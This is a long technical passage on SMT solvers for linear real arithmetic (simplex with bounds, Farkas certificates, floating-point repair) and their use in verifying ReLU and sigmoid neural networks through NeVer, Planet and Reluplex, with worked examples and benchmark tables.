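The same row also provides a short proof of the contradiction. Its coefficients are 2 for x and 1 for s1, and the violated bound on s2 gets the multiplier 1. With the definitions of s1 and s2 written out, the three inequalities are:

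- 2 times x ≤ −4 gives 2x ≤ −8
- 1 times −x + y ≤ 1 gives −x + y ≤ 1
- 1 times −x − y ≤ 3, which is x + y ≥ −3 rearranged, gives −x − y ≤ 3

The variables cancel in the sum, leaving 0 ≤ −4. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 form a *Farkas certificate*. Verifying it takes only multiplication and addition, however long the solver needed to find it.

*Farkas' lemma* states that every contradictory system has such a certificate. A finite set of inequalities, each of the form "linear term ≤ constant", has no real solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers combine them into 0 ≤ c for a negative number c. If such multipliers exist, there is no solution, because any solution would also satisfy the combined inequality. Conversely, if there is no solution, Check always stops with a row like the one for s2, and the absolute values of that row's coefficients are the multipliers.

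### Why backtracking is cheap

Before the solver tightens a bound, it saves the old one on a stack. To backtrack, it restores the old bounds and leaves the tableau unchanged, since pivots never change the solutions of the equations. It needs to save only one set of values, from the last successful Check, because values that satisfied the tighter bounds also satisfy the looser, restored ones.

After the worked conflict, for example, the solver removes s2 ≥ −3 and keeps x = −4, y = −3, s1 = 1 and s2 = −7. If the SAT solver backtracks further and removes s1 ≤ 1, the same values still satisfy x ≤ −4. An incremental solver might have needed another pivot before deleting the row for s1 ≤ 1.

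### Strict inequalities

Check sets variables exactly to their bounds, but a strict inequality such as s2 > 1 excludes its bound. Dutertre and de Moura replace s2 > 1 with s2 ≥ 1 + δ, where δ is a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number. Every bound and value becomes a pair c + kδ. The solver compares the ordinary parts c first and uses k only to break ties. The coefficients in the tableau remain ordinary fractions.

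This is correct because a solution of finitely many strict inequalities satisfies them all by some positive margin, so a small enough positive δ always exists. If Check finds a solution, the solver replaces δ with such a number. For example, y > 2 and y ≤ 3 allow y = 2 + δ, and any positive δ up to 1 gives a real solution.

The conflict between an inactive x3 and an active x4 in the two-neuron network now takes the form s1 ≤ −2 and s2 ≥ 1 + δ. The input bounds are −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2.

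| Event | Tableau afterwards | x1 | x2 | s1 | s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | s1 = −x1 + x2, s2 = x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assert s1 ≤ −2, pivot s1 and x1 | x1 = x2 − s1, s2 = 2x2 − s1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x1 is above 1, pivot x1 and x2 | x2 = x1 + s1, s2 = 2x1 + s1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Assert s2 ≥ 1 + δ | unchanged, contradiction | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The first pivot repairs s1 but raises x1 to 2, so a second pivot brings x1 back to 1. The last row then limits s2 to 2 · 1 − 2 = 0. The explanation consists of x1 ≤ 1 and the two phases. The multipliers are again 2, 1 and 1, and the inequalities add up to 0 < −1.

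### Cheap theory propagation

The simplest form of theory propagation only compares constants. If x ≥ 3 is true, then x ≥ 1 is true and x ≤ 2 is false. *Bound refinement* goes further by computing a variable's range from the ranges of the other variables in the same row.

In the network, the row s2 = 2x1 + s1 with x1 ≤ 1 and s1 ≤ −2 gives s2 ≤ 0. The atom s2 > 1 is therefore false, and the theory solver can set v4 to false before the SAT solver tries setting it to true. This is the same interval arithmetic as in bound propagation through a network, but the result depends on how the equations are currently written. The original row, s2 = x1 + x2, gives only s2 ≤ 3, which does not determine v4. Bound refinement can therefore miss implied atoms, but it never needs a pivot.

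Dutertre and de Moura compared no propagation, heuristic propagation and full propagation, and found that the heuristic method worked best. This supports the choice only indirectly, because they ran the comparison on the older solver Simplics, where full propagation used pivots and heuristic propagation did not. They also said that bound refinement had a large effect in the new solver, but later measurements are less favourable. In *SPASS-SATT*, Bromberger, Fleury and colleagues (2019) tested their solver of that name with and without bound refinement, and found that refinement helped it solve only 24 more of 6,947 integer problems.

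### The 2006 experiments

Dutertre and de Moura tested a prototype on 1,343 problems from SMT-LIB, the standard benchmark collection for SMT solvers. The problems covered real and integer arithmetic, including difference logic. Each solver had one hour and 1 GB of memory per problem. Barcelogic ran only on difference logic and Simplics only on real arithmetic, so their rows cover fewer problems.

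| Solver | SAT | UNSAT | Failed | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New solver | 412 | 869 | 62 | 74 hours |
| Yices (2005) | 358 | 756 | 229 | 195 hours |
| MathSAT 3.3.1 | 330 | 779 | 234 | 205 hours |
| Ario 1.1 | 186 | 640 | 517 | 338 hours |
| CVC Lite | 117 | 454 | 772 | 332 hours |
| Simplics | 240 | 351 | 110 | 132 hours |
| Barcelogic | 153 | 417 | 92 | 112 hours |

CVC Lite, the only solver in the table that used Fourier–Motzkin elimination, failed on more than half of the problems. The new solver was faster than Barcelogic even on difference logic, for which Barcelogic had a specialised graph algorithm. Dutertre and de Moura attributed the improvement to fast backtracking, bound refinement and the removal of variables before the search. They compared whole solvers, however, so the results do not show how much each technique contributed.

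### Better pivots

With Bland's rule, Check always terminates, but it can take a very large number of pivots. By 2013, most solvers chose the nonbasic variable that occurs in the fewest rows, which makes each pivot faster, and switched to Bland's rule only after a fixed number of pivots. Both rules repair one variable without accounting for the others, so the repair can worsen other violations.

*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, by King, Barrett and Dutertre, proposed a rule that considers all violations together. The solver adds up the amounts by which variables miss their bounds and never takes a step that increases this sum. A step that lowers the sum cannot lead back to an earlier state, so the solver needs Bland's rule only when the sum stops falling. If the minimum sum is above zero, the constraints have no solution.

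In the network example, s1 initially violates the bound s1 ≤ −2 by 2. The new rule would first raise x1 to its limit of 1, which needs no pivot and reduces the sum to 1. It would then lower x2 to −1, which brings the sum to zero with one pivot. The original Check needed two pivots to reach the same solution.

King and Barrett implemented both methods in CVC4, a later solver in the CVC family, and turned off most of its other optimisations. They tested the methods on 634 problems from SMT-LIB and 18 from the analysis of biochemical reactions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The new method solved 636 of the 652 problems, and the standard method solved 629. The new method solved eight more of the biochemical problems but one fewer of the SMT-LIB problems.

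Their measurements show why the rule made so little difference on SMT-LIB. On the problems that both methods solved, about 95% of the standard method's 34.6 million calls to Check needed no pivots, and none needed more than 2,238. On the eight biochemical problems that the standard method failed to solve, the interrupted calls had already made more than 18,000 pivots on average. With CVC4's other optimisations turned on, both methods solved all 18 biochemical problems, and the new method solved 627 SMT-LIB problems to the standard method's 625.

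### Floating-point simplex with exact repair

All these solvers compute with exact fractions, whereas commercial linear-programming packages use rounded floating-point numbers and can handle problems with millions of constraints. Faure, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2008), in *SAT modulo the theory of linear arithmetic*, tested whether an SMT solver could use such a package safely. They found that CPLEX, a leading commercial package, gave the answer SAT for these constraints:

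- −x − y + u ≤ 0
- −u + z ≤ 0
- −t + y ≤ 0
- −11z + v + 11t ≤ 0
- 11x − v ≤ −10⁻⁵
- x ≥ 10⁻⁵

The system has a Farkas certificate. Multiplying the first three inequalities by 11 and adding the next two gives 0 ≤ −10⁻⁵, so the correct answer is UNSAT. Such packages usually accept small violations. If each constraint can be off by one millionth, the weighted sum can be off by 35 millionths, which exceeds the 10 millionths needed to hide this contradiction.

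Faure and colleagues therefore checked the important answers exactly. When CPLEX reported a solution for a complete Boolean assignment, they tested it against all the constraints, and when CPLEX reported a contradiction, they used an exact solver to test the explanation. On more than three quarters of the 500 problems, fewer than 2% of the answers were wrong, and checking took little time compared with CPLEX. But the combination was no faster than their exact solver and was sometimes slower. CPLEX is built for large problems solved once, whereas an SMT solver generates many small, similar problems that need only a few pivots each.

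*On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* (Monniaux, 2009) uses a floating-point solver to choose where the exact Check starts. The solver's rounded solution is unreliable because it usually lies slightly outside the true solution set, but the solver also returns which variables are basic and which bound each nonbasic variable is at. Monniaux's program pivots the exact tableau into the same arrangement and then runs the exact Check. If the floating-point result was correct, Check stops immediately. Otherwise it continues from there, so rounding errors can make the program slower but cannot make its answer wrong.

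Check needed no further pivots for 77% of 5,736 contradictory sets of inequalities from verification problems. These problems had small coefficients and were *sparse*, meaning that each inequality contained few variables. The program was faster on them than Yices 1 but slower than Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver. It was faster than both on random *dense* problems, which had 100 inequalities over 50 variables and coefficients between −100 and 100.

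de Oliveira and Monniaux, in *Experiments on the feasibility of using a floating-point simplex*, repeated the test inside a complete SMT solver, OpenSMT, in 2012. On the 634 problems of SMT-LIB's real-arithmetic division, the floating-point solver disagreed with the exact one in only 852 of 38.6 million checks. Its own total time was 4 hours 45 minutes, compared with 5 hours 27 minutes for the exact solver. Transferring each result to the exact tableau took more time than this saved. With a four-minute limit per problem, the combined version took 13.4 hours in total and the original OpenSMT 11.1 hours. The original solved 37 problems that the combined version did not, and the combined version solved 8 that the original did not.

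Exact arithmetic was fast in these tests because the fractions stayed small. OpenSMT stores each numerator and denominator as a machine integer and uses a slower arbitrary-precision library only when one of them doesn't fit, which happened for 0.007% of the numbers it handled.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Current solvers have changed the details of the 2006 algorithm but kept its structure. *Internals of Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* (Bjørner and Nachmanson, 2025) reports that Z3 still keeps the equations fixed and adds and removes only bounds. For related atoms such as x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 2, Z3 adds a clause stating that the first implies the second, so the SAT solver can propagate the consequence by itself.

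*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026, with Dutertre as a co-author) presents a solver for program verification. The solver cannot fix its tableau in advance because its formulas contain "for all", and it produces new linear terms whenever it substitutes concrete values. It therefore adds rows during the search but never deletes them. When it backtracks, it removes the bounds on a row's variable, which makes that row harmless without a pivot. Sundance uses only Bland's rule, because Shah and colleagues valued simplicity and predictable behaviour over speed.

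In *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, Janota and Jakubův (2026) had AI agents write a solver called primo under human supervision. Primo also uses the 2006 algorithm; it prefers short rows when choosing pivots and later switches to Bland's rule. They then tuned its options automatically and compared it with OpenSMT and Yices, the two best solvers for linear real arithmetic at the 2026 SMT Competition. The table shows how many of SMT-LIB's 1,753 real-arithmetic problems each solver solved within 30 seconds. The SAT and UNSAT columns leave out 124 problems whose answer SMT-LIB does not list.

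| Solver | All 1,753 | 946 SAT problems | 683 UNSAT problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| primo, tuned | 1,599 | 890 | 614 |
| OpenSMT | 1,578 | 853 | 637 |
| Yices | 1,563 | 889 | 580 |
| primo, default | 1,536 | 857 | 585 |

OpenSMT remained the strongest on unsatisfiable problems. Primo did best with bound refinement off and only two options on. Before the search, one removes variables that are bounded on only one side. The other makes the SAT solver, when it guesses an atom, pick the truth value that matches the theory solver's current values, which may avoid a pivot. Bromberger and colleagues had found that a similar technique let SPASS-SATT solve 129 more integer problems.

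All of these solvers still use exact numbers. By default, primo works with 128-bit integers and switches to a library for larger ones. SPASS-SATT stores integers in the tableau instead of fractions, which roughly halves the work in most tableau operations. These methods work well while the numbers stay small, but every pivot multiplies coefficients and adds rows together. A pivot changes few entries in a sparse problem but most of the tableau in a dense one, where the numerators and denominators can grow with each pivot.

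Fully connected layers produce dense problems, because each neuron's equation contains every output of the previous layer. The coefficients are also long. A weight in the common 32-bit format has up to 24 significant bits, so an exact product of six weights can need 144 bits, more than primo's fast integers can hold. Floating-point solvers avoid this growth by rounding, which is why many network verifiers use them despite the risk of wrong answers. Bjørner and Nachmanson call Z3's exact arithmetic a "show-stopper" for applications that depend mainly on linear programming, citing the neural-network verifier Marabou as an example.

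## General SMT solvers on neural networks, from 2010

The first attempts at automatic verification used general solvers rather than ones built specifically for neural networks, such as Marabou. The networks had sigmoid neurons, not ReLUs. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella proved limits on the output of a network with three hidden neurons in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, calls it the first paper on automated verification of such networks. A 2001 paper had bounded a network's accuracy, but by mathematical analysis rather than with an algorithm.

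### A robot arm and boxes around the sigmoid

The network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 simulated positions, all between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They wanted to prove that no allowed combination of angles leads to a prediction outside this range. The hidden neurons used the sigmoid σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Theories that include such functions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in them.

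Their tool, NeVer, divides the horizontal axis into pieces of length p and replaces the sigmoid curve over each piece with a box. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any piece. A box of height p/4 therefore contains the curve over that piece if the bottom of the box is at the curve's value at the left end. With p = 0.5, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.622 between 0 and 0.5, and the box reaches from 0.5 to 0.625.

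With boxes in place of curves, the network becomes a Boolean combination of linear constraints. NeVer gives these constraints to HySAT, a solver for arithmetic with Boolean structure, and repeats the following steps:

1. HySAT searches for inputs for which the boxes allow an output outside the limits.
2. If there are none, the property holds, because the boxes contain everything the real network can do.
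3. If HySAT finds a small range of such inputs, NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint. An output outside the limits is a genuine counterexample.
4. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse, so NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

The table shows the results for six choices of limits, starting from p = 0.5.

| Limits in metres | Result | Rounds | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.350 | violated | 8 | 1.95 s |
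| ±0.450 | violated | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 | violated | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 | proved | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.600 | proved | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 | proved | 1 | 0.80 s |

The tightest limits NeVer could prove were 64% wider than desired. This was not apparent from ordinary testing, where the network's typical error on unseen positions was only 2.4 centimetres. Pulina and Tacchella also used the false alarms from step 4 as extra training data. When they retrained the network after each one, NeVer proved limits of ±0.45 in about three seconds.

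These times depend heavily on the boxes being coarse. When Pulina and Tacchella repeated the easy check of ±0.65 with smaller values of p, the solving time grew much faster than the size of the formula.

| p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s (27 hours) |

The longest run in the first table took only 12 rounds, so p stayed above 0.15. A property that depended on finer detail could not have been verified, even for a network with three hidden neurons.

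Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, compared the leading SMT solvers of the time on formulas of this kind and found the formulas hard enough to limit verification in practice. In 2012, Pulina and Tacchella extended the method to other properties, including local ones, but Katz and colleagues reported that it could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. According to Leofante and colleagues, a 2015 attempt to use an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic had essentially the same limits.

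### A ReLU as two guarded cases

ReLU networks need no boxes. The clauses introduced earlier for a neuron with input z and output y, (¬v ∨ y = z) and (v ∨ y = 0), describe a ReLU exactly, with one case for v true (z > 0) and one for v false. The SMT-LIB language can express both cases in one line, and Katz and colleagues used this form to test general solvers:

```
(assert (= y (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
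```

Here `ite` means "if-then-else". The line requires y to equal z if z is at least 0, and to equal 0 otherwise.

A general SMT solver assigns a Boolean variable to every atom, including the equations. The encoding of the two-neuron network therefore has two Boolean variables for the phases v3 and v4, and four for the equations x3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, x3 = 0, x4 = x1 + x2 − 1 and x4 = 0. The input ranges, the definition of x5 and the negated property x5 > 0 hold from the start.

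### Four conflicts for four cases

In the following run, the SAT solver guesses the phases, and the theory solver checks the arithmetic after each round of unit propagation. The theory solver's explanations contain equations such as x4 = 0. Resolving these explanations with the encoding's clauses replaces each equation with the phase that forced it, so the lemmas in the table contain only v3 and v4.

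| Step | Phases set | Arithmetic | What follows | 
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | x3 and x4 can be any numbers, so x5 > 0 is possible | guess v4 false, level 1 |
| 2 | v4 false | x4 = 0, so x5 = −x3 − 1, which is positive if x3 = −5 | guess v3 true, level 2 |
| 3 | v3 true, v4 false | x3 > 0, so x5 is below −1 | learn (¬v3 ∨ v4), return to level 1, v3 becomes false |
| 4 | v3 false, v4 false | x3 = x4 = 0, so x5 = −1 | learn (v3 ∨ v4), which with the previous lemma gives v4 at level 0 |
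| 5 | v4 true | x3 can still be any number, so x5 > 0 is possible | guess v3 true, level 1 |
| 6 | v3 true, v4 true | x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5 | learn (¬v3 ∨ ¬v4), v3 becomes false at level 0 |
| 7 | v3 false, v4 true | x2 ≤ x1 − 2 and x2 > 1 − x1 require x1 > 1.5, but x1 ≤ 1 | learn (v3 ∨ ¬v4), and the answer is UNSAT |

The solver refuted all four combinations of phases one at a time. Clause learning did not reduce the number of conflicts here, since plain DPLL with the same theory solver would also have reached four. A different order of guesses would not have helped either, because every contradiction in the table involves both phases. Each lemma therefore excludes exactly one combination, and the solver needs four lemmas.

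No ReLU can output −5, but the encoding allows this value at step 2 because it restricts x3 only after the solver has chosen a phase for it. If the solver had the bound x3 ≥ 0 from the start, it would derive x5 ≤ −1 at step 2 and learn v4 without considering x3's phase.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) provides this fact with a small change to the formula. It writes the inactive case as y ≤ 0 and states y ≥ 0 separately for every neuron, whatever its phase. Then v4 = false fails immediately, and the two-neuron query takes three conflicts instead of four. Solvers built for ReLU networks go further with relaxations, linear constraints that hold in both phases.

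### Why learning helps so little on larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The direct encoding gives each neuron two clauses, for a total of 600 per network, and the clauses of different neurons share no phase variables. When the solver guesses a phase, unit propagation makes one equation true and stops. The clauses alone rule out none of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases.

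In the circuit formulas on which GRASP and Chaff did so well, the output of one gate is an input of the next, so the clauses of both gates share a Boolean variable. A single guess can therefore set off a long chain of propagations, which conflict analysis can trace back to a short clause. In a neural network, the connections between neurons are linear equations, which only the theory solver handles. The SAT solver has no clause relating the phases of two neurons until the theory solver sends it a lemma.

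The solver learns useful lemmas late because the encoding doesn't constrain the value of an undecided ReLU. Each output of an ACAS Xu network is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. If one of those neurons is undecided and has a nonzero weight, it can take a value that cancels out all the others. The output constraint therefore cannot contribute to a contradiction until the solver has fixed the phase of every neuron in that layer with a nonzero weight.

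The resulting lemmas are long. With 50 such neurons, the explanation contains at least 50 phases, so the lemma excludes at most one combination in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The explanation is usually even longer, because an active neuron outputs its input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and so the phases of that layer are needed too. Later conflicts can combine such lemmas into shorter clauses, as at step 4 of the small run, but only after the solver has refuted the individual cases.

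Theory propagation has the same problem. Bound refinement works in the first hidden layer, whose neurons depend only on the inputs. There it can fix some phases before the search starts, and conflicts between phases can be short. A second-layer neuron depends on about 50 first-layer neurons, and a single undecided input neuron from that layer leaves it without an upper or lower bound. The solver then cannot fix the second-layer neuron's phase, even if that phase never changes in the real network.

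The theory solver must also handle the dense rows and long fractions described in the previous section. Katz and colleagues write that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and that a query on a large network can take millions of pivots. Each check is therefore slow, and the solver needs more checks because it lacks short lemmas.

### Measured limits

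Katz and colleagues tested four general SMT solvers on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. They also tested Gurobi, a commercial package for linear and mixed-integer programming, and their own solver, Reluplex, which handles ReLU constraints directly. For each of eight queries, the solvers had four hours to determine whether one output of the network could reach a certain value, and in all eight cases it could.

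| Solver | Queries solved, of 8 | Time per solved query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| Yices | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi's results suggest that arithmetic was the smaller problem. Gurobi computes with floating-point numbers and, according to its logs, answered quickly whenever it didn't have to split into cases, but it ran out of time on the five queries that required splitting.

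Gurobi's version of the formula also barely constrained undecided neurons. It represented the two phases by a pair of 0–1 variables and used a very large constant M to switch off the constraints of the phase that did not apply. Until Gurobi fixed those variables, it could give them fractional values such as 0.5. The constraints then allowed the neuron's input and output to differ by as much as M/2, so the only effective restriction was that the output could not be negative.

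Eight queries on two networks are a small sample, and none of the properties tested holds. On a satisfiable query, a solver can stop at the first combination of phases that works, but to prove that a property holds, it has to rule out every combination. The general solvers would therefore probably do worse on the queries that matter most for safety than they did in this test.

This limit has changed little since. Isac and colleagues found that cvc5, the successor of CVC4, solved none of the ACAS Xu queries they tried within two hours. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no further results. Their own tool PICID, which is designed for neural networks and combines a SAT solver with Marabou, solved 137 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, each within 90 minutes. They also cite earlier evidence that general SMT solvers can handle only networks with up to a few dozen neurons.

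General tools can handle larger networks if few ReLU phases are left undecided. Katz and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Bastani and others that considers only a small region around an input, within which every ReLU keeps its phase. This reduces the problem to a single linear program, but the answer covers only that region. According to Leofante and colleagues, Huang and others used an off-the-shelf SMT solver in 2017 on an image network with about 1.25 million parameters. They replaced the region around an image with a finite set of points and checked those layer by layer. Katz and colleagues point out that an UNSAT answer from this method is a proof only if the chosen points represent the whole region.

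## Solvers built for ReLU networks in 2017: Planet and Reluplex

General SMT solvers failed on the ACAS Xu networks largely because an undecided ReLU could take almost any value. Planet, a 2017 solver by Rüdiger Ehlers, addresses this by adding linear constraints that hold in both phases of the ReLU. Reluplex, published the same year by Katz and colleagues, addresses it by building the ReLU function into the simplex method and postponing the choice of phase as long as possible.

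### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the query before the search begins. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. On a graph of the output y against z, ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

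- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The boundary of the third inequality is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For a single neuron considered by itself, any tighter set of linear constraints would exclude some input-output pairs that the neuron can produce. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both bounds on z cuts the area to a quarter.

Planet starts with bounds from interval arithmetic. Once the triangle relaxation has been applied to the earlier layers, a linear program can minimise and maximise the input of a later neuron, which gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this layer-by-layer use of the relaxation.

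Fixing a phase takes only one more inequality. Adding y ≤ z makes the neuron active, because y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 then force y = z and z ≥ 0. Adding y ≤ 0 makes it inactive.

### The two-neuron network without a split

The direct encoding needed four conflicts to prove x5 ≤ 0 for the two-neuron network. Adding only the two lower sides of the triangle for x3, which are x3 ≥ 0 and x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, reduces this to two:

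1. The solver guesses that v4 is false. With x3 ≥ 0 available, this fails whatever the phase of x3, so the solver learns (v4).
2. Now v4 is true at level 0, and x4 = x1 + x2 − 1. The second bound on x3 gives x5 ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The solver learns (¬v4) and answers UNSAT.

The solver never chooses a phase for x3, because the two bounds hold in both phases. NeuralSAT, the later verifier by Duong and colleagues, learns the same two clauses on this network.

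The upper side of the triangle for x4 makes even these conflicts unnecessary. The input of x4 lies in [−4, 2], so the line is x4 ≤ 2(x1 + x2 − 1 + 4)/6, or x4 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 3)/3. For x3, two thirds of the second lower bound plus one third of the first gives x3 ≥ (−x1 + x2 + 2)/3. Substituting both into x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 cancels x2 and leaves

x5 ≤ (2/3)(x1 − 1) ≤ 0,

since x1 is at most 1. This contradicts x5 > 0 without any guess. The multipliers are 1 for the upper line, 2/3 and 1/3 for the two lower bounds and 2/3 for x1 ≤ 1, and together they form a Farkas certificate.

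| Constraints on undecided neurons | Conflicts |
| --- | --- |
| none | 4 |
| outputs are not negative | 3 |
| both lower sides of the triangle for x3 | 2 |
| the same, and the upper side for x4 | 0 |

The proof has no margin, because the relaxation allows x5 = 0 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, with x3 = 0 and x4 = 1. In the real network, x4 = 0 and x5 = −1 at that input, and the largest output anywhere in the region is −0.5. A linear-programming package that accepts only non-strict inequalities would have to test x5 ≥ 0 instead of x5 > 0. It would return this one point as a possible counterexample, and the verifier would have to split after all.

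### How Planet searches and learns

When the first linear program has a solution, Planet searches over the phases with the SAT solver MiniSat. For each partial assignment of phases, Planet adds the matching inequalities to the linear program and solves it. If there is no solution, the SAT solver needs a conflict clause. If there is a solution, Planet looks for further phases that the current ones imply, which Ehlers compares to unit propagation. In the two-neuron network, for example, making x4 active forces the input of x3 to be at least 0.5, so x3 must also be active.

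To keep the clause short, Planet uses *elastic filtering*, a technique from linear programming for finding a small set of constraints that cannot hold together:

1. Give each phase inequality a slack variable, so that the program can violate it at a price.
2. Minimise the total slack.
3. Make every inequality that needed slack rigid again, by removing its slack variable.
4. Repeat until the program has no solution. The rigid inequalities are then the explanation.

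If the SAT solver has guessed that x3 is active and x4 inactive in the version of the query with x5 ≥ 0, the two phase inequalities are x3 ≤ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 and x4 ≤ 0. With slack allowed, the only possible point is the one described above, where the first inequality holds exactly and the second needs a slack of 1. Planet makes x4 ≤ 0 rigid, finds that the program no longer has a solution, and learns (v4). Negating both guesses would have given the weaker clause (¬v3 ∨ v4).

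Each round of filtering solves another linear program, so producing a short clause can take a lot of computation. Isac and colleagues name repeated calls to a linear-programming solver as a drawback of earlier work on conflict clauses for networks. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Planet also has no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split next, so nothing steers it towards a counterexample that would end the search early.

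Ehlers tested Planet on collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition. The collision network predicts whether two vehicles will hit each other. It has 40 neurons in its first layer, a max-pooling layer and then 19 ReLU neurons. The 500 queries on it came from searching for the largest region around each training example in which the prediction stays the same. Some of these regions end very close to the decision boundary, where a loose relaxation is least useful.

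### Reluplex: repairing before splitting

Katz and colleagues represent each neuron by two variables, its input b and its output f, and require f = max(0, b). Simplex already allows variables to violate their bounds for a time and repairs them one by one. Reluplex also allows a pair (b, f) to be inconsistent for a time. It first repairs all violated bounds with ordinary simplex steps, and then repairs a broken pair in one of two ways:

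- set f to max(0, b), or
- set b to f, provided f is not negative.

Only a nonbasic variable can change directly, so if the variable to be set is basic, Reluplex first pivots it with a nonbasic one. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, and then the simplex steps start again. If the current values satisfy all bounds and all pairs, they are a solution.

The example in the Reluplex paper is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds the two. The query asks whether the output can lie in [0.5, 1] when x lies in [0, 1]. All variables start at zero, so Reluplex first raises the output to 0.5. The equation for the output then requires the first hidden neuron to output 0.5, but its input is still 0. Reluplex corrects this by raising the input to 0.5, and two further pivots bring x to 0.5 and the other neuron's input to −0.5. That neuron's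 output is already 0, which is the correct ReLU value, so Reluplex returns SAT without having to choose a phase for either neuron.

On an unsatisfiable query, no sequence of repairs can succeed. The table shows one possible run on the two-neuron network, with the query x5 ≥ 0. The simplex part constrains the outputs of x3 and x4 only to the intervals [0, 2.5] and [0, 2]. This relaxation is much weaker than the triangle.

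| Step | x1, x2 | x3: input, output | x4: input, output | x5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| 1. Raise x5 to its bound | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| 2. Repair x3 by raising its output | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0 |
| 3. Repair x4 by raising its input | 0, 3 | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 4. Bring x2 back to 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 5. Repair x3 by raising its output | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2.5 | 0 |
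| 6. Bring the output of x4 back to 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |

Step 6 restores the values from step 4, so the same repairs could repeat forever. To prevent this, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits on the pair when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment. One branch gives the neuron's input a lower bound of 0 (active), and the other gives it an upper bound of 0 (inactive). If the simplex strategy always terminates, this limit ensures that the whole search does too.

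### Tightening bounds

Reluplex can often avoid the split by deriving tighter bounds from the tableau, using the bound refinement of DPLL(T) solvers, until only one phase is possible. For the two-neuron network, this is enough to finish the proof:

1. Since x4 = x5 + x3 + 1 and neither x5 nor x3 can be negative, x4 is at least 1. It must be active.
2. Since x4 is at most 2, the same equation limits x3 to 1.
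3. An active x4 with an output of at least 1 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 2. As x1 is at most 1, x2 is at least 1, and the input of x3 is at least −0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 1. So x3 is active too, and its output is at least 1.
4. The first equation now gives x4 ≥ 2, so x4 = 2 and x1 + x2 = 3. This is possible only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2.
5. At that input, x3 is 1.5, which contradicts the limit of 1 from step 2.

Forward interval propagation alone had given only x5 ≤ 1. The proof succeeds here because bounds also propagate backward from the output constraint. In a real run, the result depends on the current form of the equations in the tableau, because the rule uses one row at a time.

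SMT solvers usually refine bounds sparingly because frequent refinement takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues found refining them often worthwhile, since each neuron phase that refinement fixes can avoid a split. They refined the bounds of one variable after every pivot and the bounds of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, refinement often fixed the phases of all the others.

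When a lower bound exceeds an upper bound, Reluplex works out which splits caused it and backjumps, as a CDCL solver does.

Reluplex computes in floating point for speed, using a modified version of the open-source package GLPK. After every 5,000 pivots, it substitutes its current values into the original equations and adds up the errors. If the sum exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds the tableau from the original tableau with a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not guarantee correct answers, so their UNSAT results are not strictly proofs.

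### The ACAS Xu networks

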